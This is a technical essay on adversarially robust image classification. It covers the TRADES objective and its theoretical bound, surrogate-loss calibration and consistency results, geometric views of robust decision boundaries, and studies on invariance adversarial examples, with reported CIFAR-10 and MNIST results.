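Zhang and colleagues call their bound the tightest that can hold for all distributions and classifiers. They base this on Theorem 3.2, which covers surrogate losses that approach zero for large margins. For any t between 0 and 1, they construct a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the left-hand side of the bound equals t and the right-hand side is arbitrarily close to t.

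The construction has two possible inputs, each at least as likely to be positive as negative, and a classifier that labels both negative. For example, with the hinge loss, η = 0.8 for both inputs and both scores just below zero, the classifier's error is 80% and the lowest possible error is 20%, so the left-hand side of the bound is 0.6. The surrogate excess is also 0.6 (1.0 − 0.4). Both scores have the same sign, so a small enough λ makes the penalty zero, and the two sides of the bound are equal.

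This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and its whole excess comes from natural error. Theorem 3.2 therefore shows that no smaller function can replace ψ⁻¹ in a bound that must hold for every distribution. It does not show that the penalty is close to a nonzero boundary error, that the bound is tight for a trained network on real images, or that minimising the bound leads to the lowest robust error.

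### The algorithm

For images with many classes, TRADES minimises

average of [ L(p(x), y) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, L is a loss such as cross-entropy, and the penalty weight β is 1/λ. The penalty is now usually the KL divergence between the outputs on the unaltered and the adversarial image, as described in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026). Cross-entropy is this divergence plus the entropy of p(x), which does not depend on δ, so both forms lead to the same search for a perturbation.

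On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, one training update goes as follows:

1. Run the network on each unaltered image x to get p(x).
2. Make a copy x′ and add a small random number to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient of L(p(x), p(x′)) with respect to the pixels of x′, move each pixel by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and project back into the allowed set.
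4. Repeat step 3 until the copy has taken ten steps.
5. Add the ordinary loss on x to β times the penalty at the final x′, and update the parameters with the gradient of the sum.

As in virtual adversarial training (VAT), the search needs a random start because the gradient is zero at the unaltered image. TRADES takes ten gradient steps where VAT usually takes one, so its search can change direction as the gradient changes.

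TRADES also searches differently from adversarial logit pairing, which looks for a perturbation that raises the loss against the true label. TRADES looks for the perturbation that changes the output most, regardless of the label. Its penalty can therefore use unlabelled images, as VAT's does, and only the ordinary loss on unaltered images uses true labels. Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, and TRADES, with its ten-step search, is similarly slow.

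### What the proof does not cover

Several steps separate the theorem from this algorithm:

- Training minimises the ordinary loss, not ψ⁻¹ of the surrogate excess. Zhang and colleagues left out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to make up for it approximately. No constant can do this exactly. With the exponential loss, raising the surrogate excess from 0.02 to 0.08 raises the allowed extra error from 20% to 39%, so quadrupling one only doubles the other.
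- The theorem covers two classes. Cross-entropy is calibrated for natural error with many classes, but Zhang and colleagues do not prove a bound on boundary error for that case. They also move λ from inside φ to the outside, where it does a different job.
- The KL divergence replaces φ in the penalty, and it can be far below 1 when the label changes.
- PGD may miss the worst perturbation. The penalty it finds is a lower estimate of something that was meant to be an upper bound, so even the penalty from the theorem could come out smaller than the boundary error.
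- The theorem is about averages over all possible data, whereas training uses a limited sample.

Bertolace and colleagues address the limited sample using a different surrogate loss, max(0, 2 − m/ζ), where m is the margin and ζ is the classifier's Lipschitz constant times the perturbation radius. They show that, with high probability, robust error is at most the average of this loss over the training examples plus two corrections. The first depends only on the sample size and the required confidence, and is about 0.005 for 50,000 examples and 95% confidence. The second depends on how flexible the class of classifiers is. For linear classifiers with bounded inputs and weights, it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, regardless of the number of pixels. Deep networks are far more flexible, and it is still difficult to find a small Lipschitz constant for them.

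### Why the KL penalty does not count crossings

Suppose that a perturbation moves the probabilities for an image from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The image has reached the decision boundary, and the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, is

0.60 ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ 0.173 − 0.122 + 0 ≈ 0.05

For another image the probabilities move from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). This image keeps its label easily, but the divergence is

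0.98 ln(0.98/0.80) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.15) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.199 − 0.027 − 0.016 ≈ 0.16

The penalty is three times as large for the image whose label is not at risk of changing, so it does not count boundary crossings. Increasing β would not make it an upper bound on boundary error either, because an image that starts very close to the boundary can change its label with almost no penalty.

A small divergence does rule out a boundary crossing when the network is confident enough. By Pinsker's inequality, no class's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). If the divergence stays below 0.02 for every allowed perturbation, no probability changes by more than 0.1, and an image whose top class leads by more than 0.2 keeps its label. To keep the boundary away from an image, TRADES therefore needs both the ordinary loss to build up this lead and the penalty to limit how much a perturbation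 can reduce it.

Cross-entropy stays closer to the theorem. With two classes, it is at least ln 2, about 0.69, whenever the perturbed output has reached or crossed the boundary. Of the two images above, the one at the boundary has the higher cross-entropy, 0.95 against 0.27. But 0.90 of that 0.95 is the entropy of the original output, which would be present without any perturbation. Similarly, if the score does not change, the penalty in Theorem 3.1 is φ(f(x)²/λ), which is small only when the score is well away from zero. Both penalties therefore favour confident outputs as well as stable ones, whereas the KL divergence is zero for any output that stays the same.

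### The results of 2019

Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES mainly with 20 steps of PGD, a usual attack at the time. Their figures for boundary error are therefore lower limits. In one experiment they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different penalty weights:

| Penalty weight β | Natural error | Estimated boundary error | Estimated robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
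| 0.4 | 12.1% | 46.4% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 32.7% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

The penalty lowers the boundary error, as intended, but with diminishing returns. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the boundary error by 22.5 points and adds 4.3 points of natural error. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers the boundary error by 1.6 points and adds 1.2 points of natural error, so robust error falls by only 0.4 points, little more than the uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3 points that Zhang and colleagues report for these settings. Even at β = 5, the attack flips 38% of the network's correct answers, compared with 71% at β = 0.1.

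The rise in natural error depends on the task. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the same increase in β lowered the boundary error from 8.3% to 3.5% and raised the natural error by only 0.25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because digits are easier to classify.

For the main comparison they used a larger network, WRN-34-10, and trained it in several ways:

| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 PGD steps |
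|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| Adversarial training | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| Ordinary loss plus loss on adversarial copies | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Stability training (Gaussian noise) | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Gradient penalty | 95.34% | 0.00% |

TRADES with β = 6 was 9 points more robust than adversarial training at nearly the same natural accuracy. Stability training, whose penalty uses random noise instead of a search, produced a network with almost no robustness to PGD, which shows how much the search matters.

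The 9-point lead depends on the set-up and the attack. In Qin and colleagues' later comparison, TRADES led by less than a point under the all-class attack, although its natural accuracy was almost 3 points higher. The original 56.61% is therefore weak evidence of how much TRADES improves on adversarial training in general.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the β = 1 network with adversarial examples made on other networks. Examples from an ordinary network lowered its accuracy only from 88.64% to 87.60%, and examples from an adversarially trained network lowered it to 70.14%. Both attacks were much weaker than PGD on the network itself, so neither is evidence of gradient masking.

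An entry based on TRADES won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. The networks classified images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and returned only a label. The five best entries from the untargeted attack track searched for the smallest perturbation that made each network misclassify an image. The mean ℓ2 length of these perturbations was 11.41% greater for the TRADES entry than for the runner-up. This score estimates the distance to the boundary, so it does not depend on choosing one radius. Because the attackers could not see the networks' gradients, the true distances may be considerably shorter than those they found.

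### Does minimising the surrogate minimise robust error?

Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound on the gap between robust error and the lowest possible natural error. In some cases no classifier can make this gap small, as in an example that Zhang and colleagues constructed from narrow stripes of alternating classes. The bound is then large for every classifier, and the theorem does not establish whether the classifier that minimises the bound also has the lowest robust error.

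A surrogate loss with this stronger property is consistent, meaning that robust error approaches its minimum whenever the average surrogate loss approaches its own. Calibration for robust error is the corresponding condition at each input. The two are easy to confuse, partly because papers use the terms differently. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) notes that what it calls consistency in ordinary classification is often called calibration elsewhere.

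Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error when the classifier is linear and the data can have any distribution. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so an input's score is its ℓ2 distance from the boundary, and an adversary can cause an error whenever the margin is ε or less.

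Their argument concerns inputs for which both labels are equally likely. The average loss for a score s is then ½[φ(s) + φ(−s)]. If φ is convex, this average is convex and symmetric around zero, so it has a minimum at s = 0, on the decision boundary. With the logistic loss, for example, the average is 1 at s = 0 and 1.17 at s = 1. But the robust error is 100% for scores within ε of zero, where an adversary can make the prediction wrong for either label, and only 50% for scores further away. Minimising the loss therefore puts these inputs where the robust error is highest.

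Some non-convex losses avoid this, such as the shifted ramp φ(m) = min(1, max(0, (2 − m)/2)). For an input with equally likely labels and ε = 0.1, its average loss is 1 on the boundary, 0.975 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.75 at a distance of 1. In an example that Bao and colleagues plot, 1.2% of the points lie within 0.1 of the boundary after training with a shifted ramp loss, compared with 10.4% with a shifted hinge loss. However, the ramp defined above is flat for all negative margins, so misclassified inputs contribute nothing to the gradient.

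Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, extended the negative result to the loss used in adversarial training, which is the maximum of a convex φ over all allowed perturbations. The result holds for many kinds of classifier, including networks with one layer of ReLU units. Again take an input with equally likely labels, and let a and b be the lowest and highest scores within the radius. The loss is φ(a) if the label is +1 and φ(−b) if it is −1. Because φ is convex, the average of the two is at least φ((a − b)/2), which is at least φ(0) because a ≤ b and φ never increases. A network that returns a score of zero everywhere reaches this minimum, but its robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for a network that always answers "positive".

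Even a calibrated loss need not be consistent. Bao and colleagues claimed otherwise in the first version of their paper, but withdrew the claim after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample. In it, points on a disc are labelled by which side of a straight line they fall on, but some labels are flipped, with carefully chosen probabilities that vary across the disc. The line remains the best linear classifier for robust error, but minimising any continuous margin loss gives a different one. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) also concludes that no convex margin loss can be consistent for robust error.

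These papers do not analyse the TRADES objective. Bao and colleagues mention Theorem 3.1 only to note that its second term needs numerical approximation. But we can test TRADES on the same problem, where both labels are equally likely everywhere. With the two-class objective, the hinge loss and λ = 1, a constant score of 0 gives an ordinary loss of 1 and a penalty of 1, while a constant score of 1 gives the same ordinary loss and no penalty. The minimum is away from the boundary, so the objective in the theorem passes this test, which adversarial training fails.

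The KL divergence version fails this test. For any constant output its penalty is zero, so only the cross-entropy remains, and that is lowest when both classes have a probability of 0.5. Replacing φ with the KL divergence therefore removes a safeguard as well as the bound.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs, because people usually agree on what a photograph shows. Bao and colleagues prove that convex losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers if η stays far enough from 0.5. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives conditions under which calibrated losses are also consistent, including that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that consistency for a particular distribution depends on whether the classifier with the lowest robust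 error is unique. It is not unique when the labels are equally likely, because always answering "positive" and always answering "negative" are equally good.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that poor surrogate losses may explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than natural accuracy in practice. Because their experiments use simulated data, the results show that the problem can occur but not that it limits networks trained on CIFAR-10. Simulations by Bao and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation, because calibrated losses appeared to be consistent even in some settings where the known conditions do not hold.

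*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) covers H-consistency bounds, which limit how far a classifier's error can be above the lowest error in its own class of models, given its surrogate excess. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies the related question for robust error. A bound of this kind for the KL version of TRADES would justify that version more directly than Theorem 3.1 does, because it would compare the classifier's robust error with the best achievable robust error instead of the best natural error.

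## Whether the boundary error can be driven to zero

Raising the penalty weight in TRADES lowered the boundary error on CIFAR-10 from 65% to 31% but also raised the natural error. This trade-off could come from the data, if no classifier can do much better, or from the way networks learn. In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues constructed a distribution for which it comes from the data.

### Stripes as narrow as the radius

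In one example, the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive, so ε = 0.1 gives ten stripes. The most accurate classifier labels every stripe correctly and has no natural error. But every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an adversary can flip every answer, and both boundary error and robust error are 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary, so its robust error equals its natural error of 50%, the lowest robust error any classifier can reach here.

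Minimising the TRADES objective favours the accurate classifier as the penalty weight approaches zero and the constant classifier as the weight grows. No value of the weight makes both the natural error and the boundary error small.

The boundary error in this example depends on the width of the stripes. If they were 10ε wide, only inputs within ε of an edge would be at risk, and the accurate classifier's boundary error would be about 20%. If there were also no inputs within ε of an edge, the boundary error would be zero. Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust therefore depends on how much empty space lies between the classes.

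### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this space in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances in the ℓ∞ norm. Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | First distance divided by ε |
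|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are more than 2ε, so a boundary can stay at least ε away from both classes.

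Yang and colleagues proved that if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class whose nearest member is closest. For example, a cat image is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image stays closer to the cats and keeps its label.

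Dividing each distance by r gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so the score changes by at most 1 when the input moves by r. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

The proof uses the distance to every possible cat image, including those nobody has photographed. If the rule uses only the training images, it becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which mislabels a new cat if the closest training image shows a dog. The distances in the table don't rule this out, because they don't measure how far a new cat is from the training cats.

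Large distances between samples are also weak evidence of space between classes. If each input in the striped example had 3,071 further coordinates, each a random number between 0 and 1 unrelated to the label, the classes would still touch, and the most accurate classifier would still have a robust error of 100%. Yet every pair among 50,000 such inputs would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart, because two inputs are nearly certain to differ by that much in at least one coordinate. By the measure in the table, these classes would look better separated than those of any real dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about everything a class can contain, whereas their measurements are of samples.

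A better argument starts from researchers' usual assumption that a person would give a photograph the same label after any change of 8/255. If that is true, human judgement is itself a classifier with almost no boundary error at that radius. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) instead assumes that some labels are uncertain. No classifier can then be right about every input in an ambiguous neighbourhood, so robust accuracy has a ceiling below 100%.

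Even where a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks and attacked them with ten steps of PGD. With TRADES at a penalty weight of 6, robust accuracy was 91% on the training images but only 49% on the test images. With adversarial training, the figures were 93% and 44%. The networks had learned to be robust around the training images, but this robustness mostly did not extend to new ones.

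Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap between training and test robust accuracy for the TRADES network. Robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on the test images, but most of the narrowing came from the training images, where it fell from 91% to 79%. Dropout did not improve the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

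### When there is no gap between the classes

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, studied the opposite case, where inputs fill the whole space and the probability of each label changes gradually. Some inputs then lie close to any boundary, so the question is how small the total error can be.

They measure a classifier's exposure by its boundary susceptibility probability, the probability that an input lies within ε of another input to which the classifier gives a different label. Unlike boundary error, it also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In the first section's example, the boundary error was 28% and the classifier mislabelled 15 of 100 images. If 9 of those 15 are also within ε of the boundary, the boundary susceptibility probability is 37%. For a given classifier and radius, it depends only on where the inputs lie, so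 one could estimate it without labels.

Let the natural excess be a classifier's natural error minus the lowest possible natural error, and the adversarial excess its robust error minus that same lowest natural error. For every classifier and every distribution with two classes,

½ (natural excess + susceptibility) ≤ adversarial excess ≤ natural excess + susceptibility

The factor of two arises because an input where the adversary can reach both answers always counts as 1 in the susceptibility, but its adversarial excess lies between 0.5 (labels equally likely) and 1 (label certain). For example, if the label of such an input is positive with probability 0.8, one of the two answers is wrong whichever label occurs, so the expected robust error is 1. The best possible natural error is 0.2, so the excess is 0.8.

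The third step in the proof of the TRADES bound replaces the boundary error with this susceptibility. The inequality shows that the replacement at most doubles the sum of the two error terms.

Now suppose that most inputs along a line are more likely to be negative, except in a region of width h where positive is slightly more likely. A classifier has two options:

- It can erase the region by answering "negative" throughout. This adds natural error in proportion to the width of the region and to how far the label probabilities there are from even. If s measures how smoothly the probabilities vary, they can differ from one half by about hˢ, so the cost is about h × hˢ = h^(s+1).
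- It can keep the region. The natural error stays at its minimum, but the classifier now has boundaries at the region's edges, and the inputs within ε of them are susceptible. This costs about ε, however wide the region is.

Ignoring constant factors, erasing a region and keeping it add equally to the objective at the break-even width, ε^(1/(s+1)). With s = 1 and ε = 0.01, this width is 0.1. Erasing a region of width 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the objective, which is less than the 0.01 added by keeping it. Erasing a region of width 0.2 would add 0.04, so it is better to keep it.

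The total cost depends on how many such regions there are. Zhang, Peng and Yang limit this with an exponent a. They assume that the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of one half is at most proportional to tᵃ, so a small a allows many ambiguous inputs. If the product a × s is below 1, the number of regions of width h can be as large as h^(as−1). Multiplying this number by ε at the break-even width gives

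unavoidable cost ≈ ε^(s(1+a)/(s+1))

If a × s is above 1, ambiguous inputs are rarer and the error is proportional to ε. If a × s equals 1, the error is also proportional to ε, but with an extra logarithmic factor when s is above 1.

A second term, n^(−s(1+a)/(2s+d)), covers the error from learning with only n examples in d dimensions. More data reduces this term but not the first, which would remain even if the distribution were known exactly. If the smoothness differs between directions, the first term depends only on the least smooth direction. These are worst-case rates, so at least one distribution of this kind has an error of this order, but others may have less.

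In one dimension with s = 1, a = ½ and a radius that shrinks as ε = 1/√n, the best achievable adversarial excess is of order n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also have a natural excess of the best possible order, n^(−1/2), its adversarial excess can be no better than order n^(−1/3). With a million examples and constant factors ignored, ε is 0.001 and the two adversarial excesses are about 0.0056 and 0.01, so requiring the best natural accuracy raises the adversarial excess by a factor of about 1.8.

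The method that achieves these rates fits simple curves within small cells. When the main limit is the radius rather than the amount of data, it uses cells about as wide as the break-even width, which smooths away regions not worth keeping. Zhang, Peng and Yang tested it on a breast cancer dataset with three features. Its test error averaged 6.35% over 17 radii, including zero, compared with 6.79% for an adversarially trained network and 7.01% for TRADES.

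The method would be useless for photographs. With 3,072 pixel values and 50,000 examples, the second term is about 0.99 for the same s and a. The rates also assume that the density of inputs is above some minimum everywhere in the space, which is false of photographs. Because of this assumption, the result does not contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which assumes empty space between the classes.

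### Adversarial training as a penalty on perimeter

The cost of keeping a region comes from the length of its border. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, made this idea exact for two classes:

robust error = natural error + ε × perimeter

Here the perimeter is the boundary error divided by ε, so the equation is the identity from the first section in another form. This form is useful because many results in geometry concern perimeters.

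For a small radius ε, the inputs at risk lie in two thin strips, one on each side of the boundary. The share of inputs in these strips is proportional to ε times the boundary's length, weighted by how densely the inputs lie along it. This weighted length, or perimeter, is large when a long, winding boundary runs through a crowded region, and parts of the boundary in empty space add nothing to it. Minimising robust error therefore means finding regions that fit the labels well without a long boundary through the data.

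Bungert and colleagues also show that this problem has an exact convex version. It replaces the classifier with a function that can take any value between 0 and 1, and thresholding an optimal function gives an optimal classifier. This does not make adversarial training of networks a convex problem, because the convex version allows any such function of the input, while training adjusts a network's parameters, and the network's output is not a convex function of those parameters.

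García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, tracked the optimal boundary as the radius grows from zero. To a first approximation, it moves by mean curvature flow, in which every point moves towards the inside of the bend at a speed proportional to the curvature, so bumps flatten and small islands shrink. A second term in their equation depends on how the density of inputs varies. The predicted flattening agrees with the flatter boundary that Paiton and colleagues measured after adversarial training, although their networks had ten classes and the theory covers two.

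Suppose that inputs fill a unit square evenly and that both labels are equally likely on a circle of radius 0.25. The probability of a positive label rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 towards the centre and falls at the same rate outwards. The most accurate boundary is the circle itself, and at ε = 0.01 its boundary error is about 1.59%. Shrinking the circle shortens the boundary but gives a thin ring of inputs the less likely label. The sum of natural and boundary error is lowest at a radius of about 0.23, where the boundary error is 1.44% and the natural error is only 0.07 points higher than before. The best robust classifier therefore still has most of the original boundary error.

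In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved a general upper bound on how far apart the two boundaries can be. Within a bounded part of the space, they measure the largest distance from a point in one classifier's positive region to the other classifier's positive region. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, this distance is at most a constant times ε. If the boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε, because rounding off a sharp corner can move the boundary further. The proof assumes that there is only one most accurate classifier, and that the preference for one label over the other grows at least in proportion to the distance from that classifier's boundary.

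*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, as the radius ε approaches zero, adversarial training selects the classifier with the smallest perimeter among those that are most accurate.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.031, this factor is 0.999, so the bound was almost uninformative for images. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, but the constants do. In the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to the dimension, so the new bound may not be informative for images either.

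Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite data, but they need ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images at the usual radius, even the lowest C makes this a number with about 7,000 digits. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a network can learn the optimal boundary from a realistic amount of data.

If the smooth theory applied to photographs, natural accuracy should fall only slightly at small radii. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 93.8% with ordinary training to 84.5% with TRADES. That drop would again suggest that learning is the main problem, but nobody knows whether 8/255 counts as a small radius in these theorems.

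### When the true label changes within the radius

In all of these results, any change in the predicted label within the radius counts as a mistake. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the true label may also change. If a small alteration turns a 3 into something people read as a 5, a classifier that still outputs "3" is wrong. They call such an input an invariance adversarial example. Under the usual robust error, the output "3" counts as correct, so a lower measured boundary error can hide new mistakes.

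The problem arises because norms don't match human perception. In one example, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. If the radius is smaller than 19, a classifier may still change its output on meaningless noise just outside it. If the radius is larger, the classifier has to give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch. A better distance does not avoid the difficulty, because a distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification problem through nearest neighbours.

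To test this on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 test digits and automatically moved each one towards a similar-looking digit from another class. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

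They then tested a network proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for altered digits that people would label differently.

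Robust training made networks disagree with people more often about altered digits whose correct label had changed. On 21 such digits, altered automatically within a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. The sample is small, but across networks trained with a range of radii, agreement with people also fell as the training radius increased.

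Such a network can still do well on test images because datasets are more regular than real-world data. For example, the number of bright pixels should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and it remains informative after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

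These results also weaken the evidence from distances between classes. On MNIST, the closest training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so Yang and colleagues' construction would keep each image's label constant under changes of up to 0.37. But Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by only 0.3 in ways that changed how people read them. The altered images lie between the classes and are absent from the dataset, so distances measured on the dataset don't account for them.

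The objection matters less at the radius that most CIFAR-10 research uses. Tramèr and colleagues cite examples in which changes of 25/255 and 32/255 fooled people or moved an image from one class to another, but these changes are three to four times the usual 8/255. On ImageNet, they cite a change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Kannan and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing at that radius. Driving the boundary error to zero therefore makes sense only at radii where the true label does not change.

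### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the loss that adversarial training minimises. This loss compares the network's output on a perturbed image with the true label probabilities of the original image. Suppose that the true probability of "cat" is 50% for an image and 70% for a perturbed copy within the radius. A network that outputs both values correctly is still penalised at the copy, where the KL divergence is about 0.09. Minimising this loss therefore favours outputs that are too smooth.

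The alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the output on each perturbed image with the true probabilities for that same image. It still takes the worst case within the perturbation radius, but a network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere now has zero loss, so accuracy and robustness have the same optimum.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for perturbed photographs, so one can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues instead replace the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. Let K be the average, over all images, of the largest distance between the true probabilities at an image and at any point within the radius. Then

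|usual robust loss − K| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust loss + K

While the usual loss is high, reducing it lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once the loss falls below K, reducing it further raises the lower limit, because the network is becoming smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues suggest this as one explanation of why robust accuracy on test images can fall late in adversarial training. They can't compute K for real images, so they can't use it to decide when to stop training.

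Pang and colleagues found that plain distances trained poorly, so they used the squared error, for which a related bound holds. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared error raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack went from 49.1% to 49.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. A larger network, trained with a million additional generated images and a penalty weight of 3, reached 88.6% natural and 60.9% robust accuracy. With a weight of 6, the same network reached 86.6% and 60.8%, so the choice of weight also accounts for part of the reported natural accuracy.

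Counting errors in the same way would mean comparing the predicted label of each perturbed input with that input's own true label. This would reverse the result for the striped example. The accurate classifier is right about every input the adversary can produce, so its robust error would be zero, while the constant classifier's would be 100%. This method would also count an error whenever a network keeps the old label for one of Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits.

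Pang and colleagues evaluate their networks with the usual robust error instead of this count. The two are identical under their assumption that the true label never changes within the radius. On CIFAR-10, their proposal therefore changes how a network trains but not how researchers measure its boundary error. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice and suggest that too little training data could be the cause.

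## What the TRADES penalty does during training

Part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness may come from how training lowers the TRADES penalty, which measures the difference between the network's outputs on an unaltered image and on its perturbed copy. Gradient descent can shrink this difference by moving the copy's output towards the original's, which makes the network more stable. But it can also move the original's output towards the copy's, which makes the network less sure of an answer that may have been right.

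Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.5 for the copy, and the penalty is the squared difference. The penalty's gradient has the same magnitude for both values, so if nothing else acted on them, they would meet at 0.7. If training instead treats the 0.9 as a constant, which is called a stop-gradient, only the copy's value moves, and it ends at 0.9. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) applies a stop-gradient to the original's output, but TRADES backpropagates through both outputs.

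### Opposing gradients

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied the two paths separately. They began with a simple penalty on the network's internal representation, the list of numbers its last layer uses to compute the class scores. They trained the network to minimise the ordinary loss on both the original and the copy, plus a multiple of the cosine distance between the two representations.

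The gradients of two losses conflict when their dot product is negative, so a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. With the simple penalty, over 40% of the parameters received opposing gradients from the penalty and the classification losses.

Two unrelated gradients would disagree in sign for about half of the parameters, so this figure is less striking than it may seem. The cosine similarity between the penalty's gradient and the classification loss's gradient was also close to zero. Overall, the penalty therefore pushed the parameters in a direction largely unrelated to classification, rather than directly against it.

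Waseda and colleagues got better evidence by using one path at a time. The conflict was strong when the penalty could move only the original's representation towards the copy's, and it mostly disappeared when the penalty could move only the copy's towards the original's. In the second case, the average cosine similarity for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.06 to 0.68.

However, removing the conflict did not reliably improve the network. Waseda and colleagues traced this to batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Perturbed images produce different means and variances from unaltered ones, so shared statistics fit neither group well. Blocking the second path worsened this mismatch because the representations of the two groups then became more different.

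Their remedy is to keep separate normalisation statistics and scaling parameters for original and perturbed images during training. After training, the network uses the set for perturbed images on every input, so it doesn't need to know which inputs an adversary has altered. Each cell below gives natural accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

| Data and network | Simple penalty | Second path blocked | Separate normalisation | Both changes |
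|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.93% / 46.50% | 82.47% / 45.21% | 84.35% / 47.96% | 85.51% / 49.30% |
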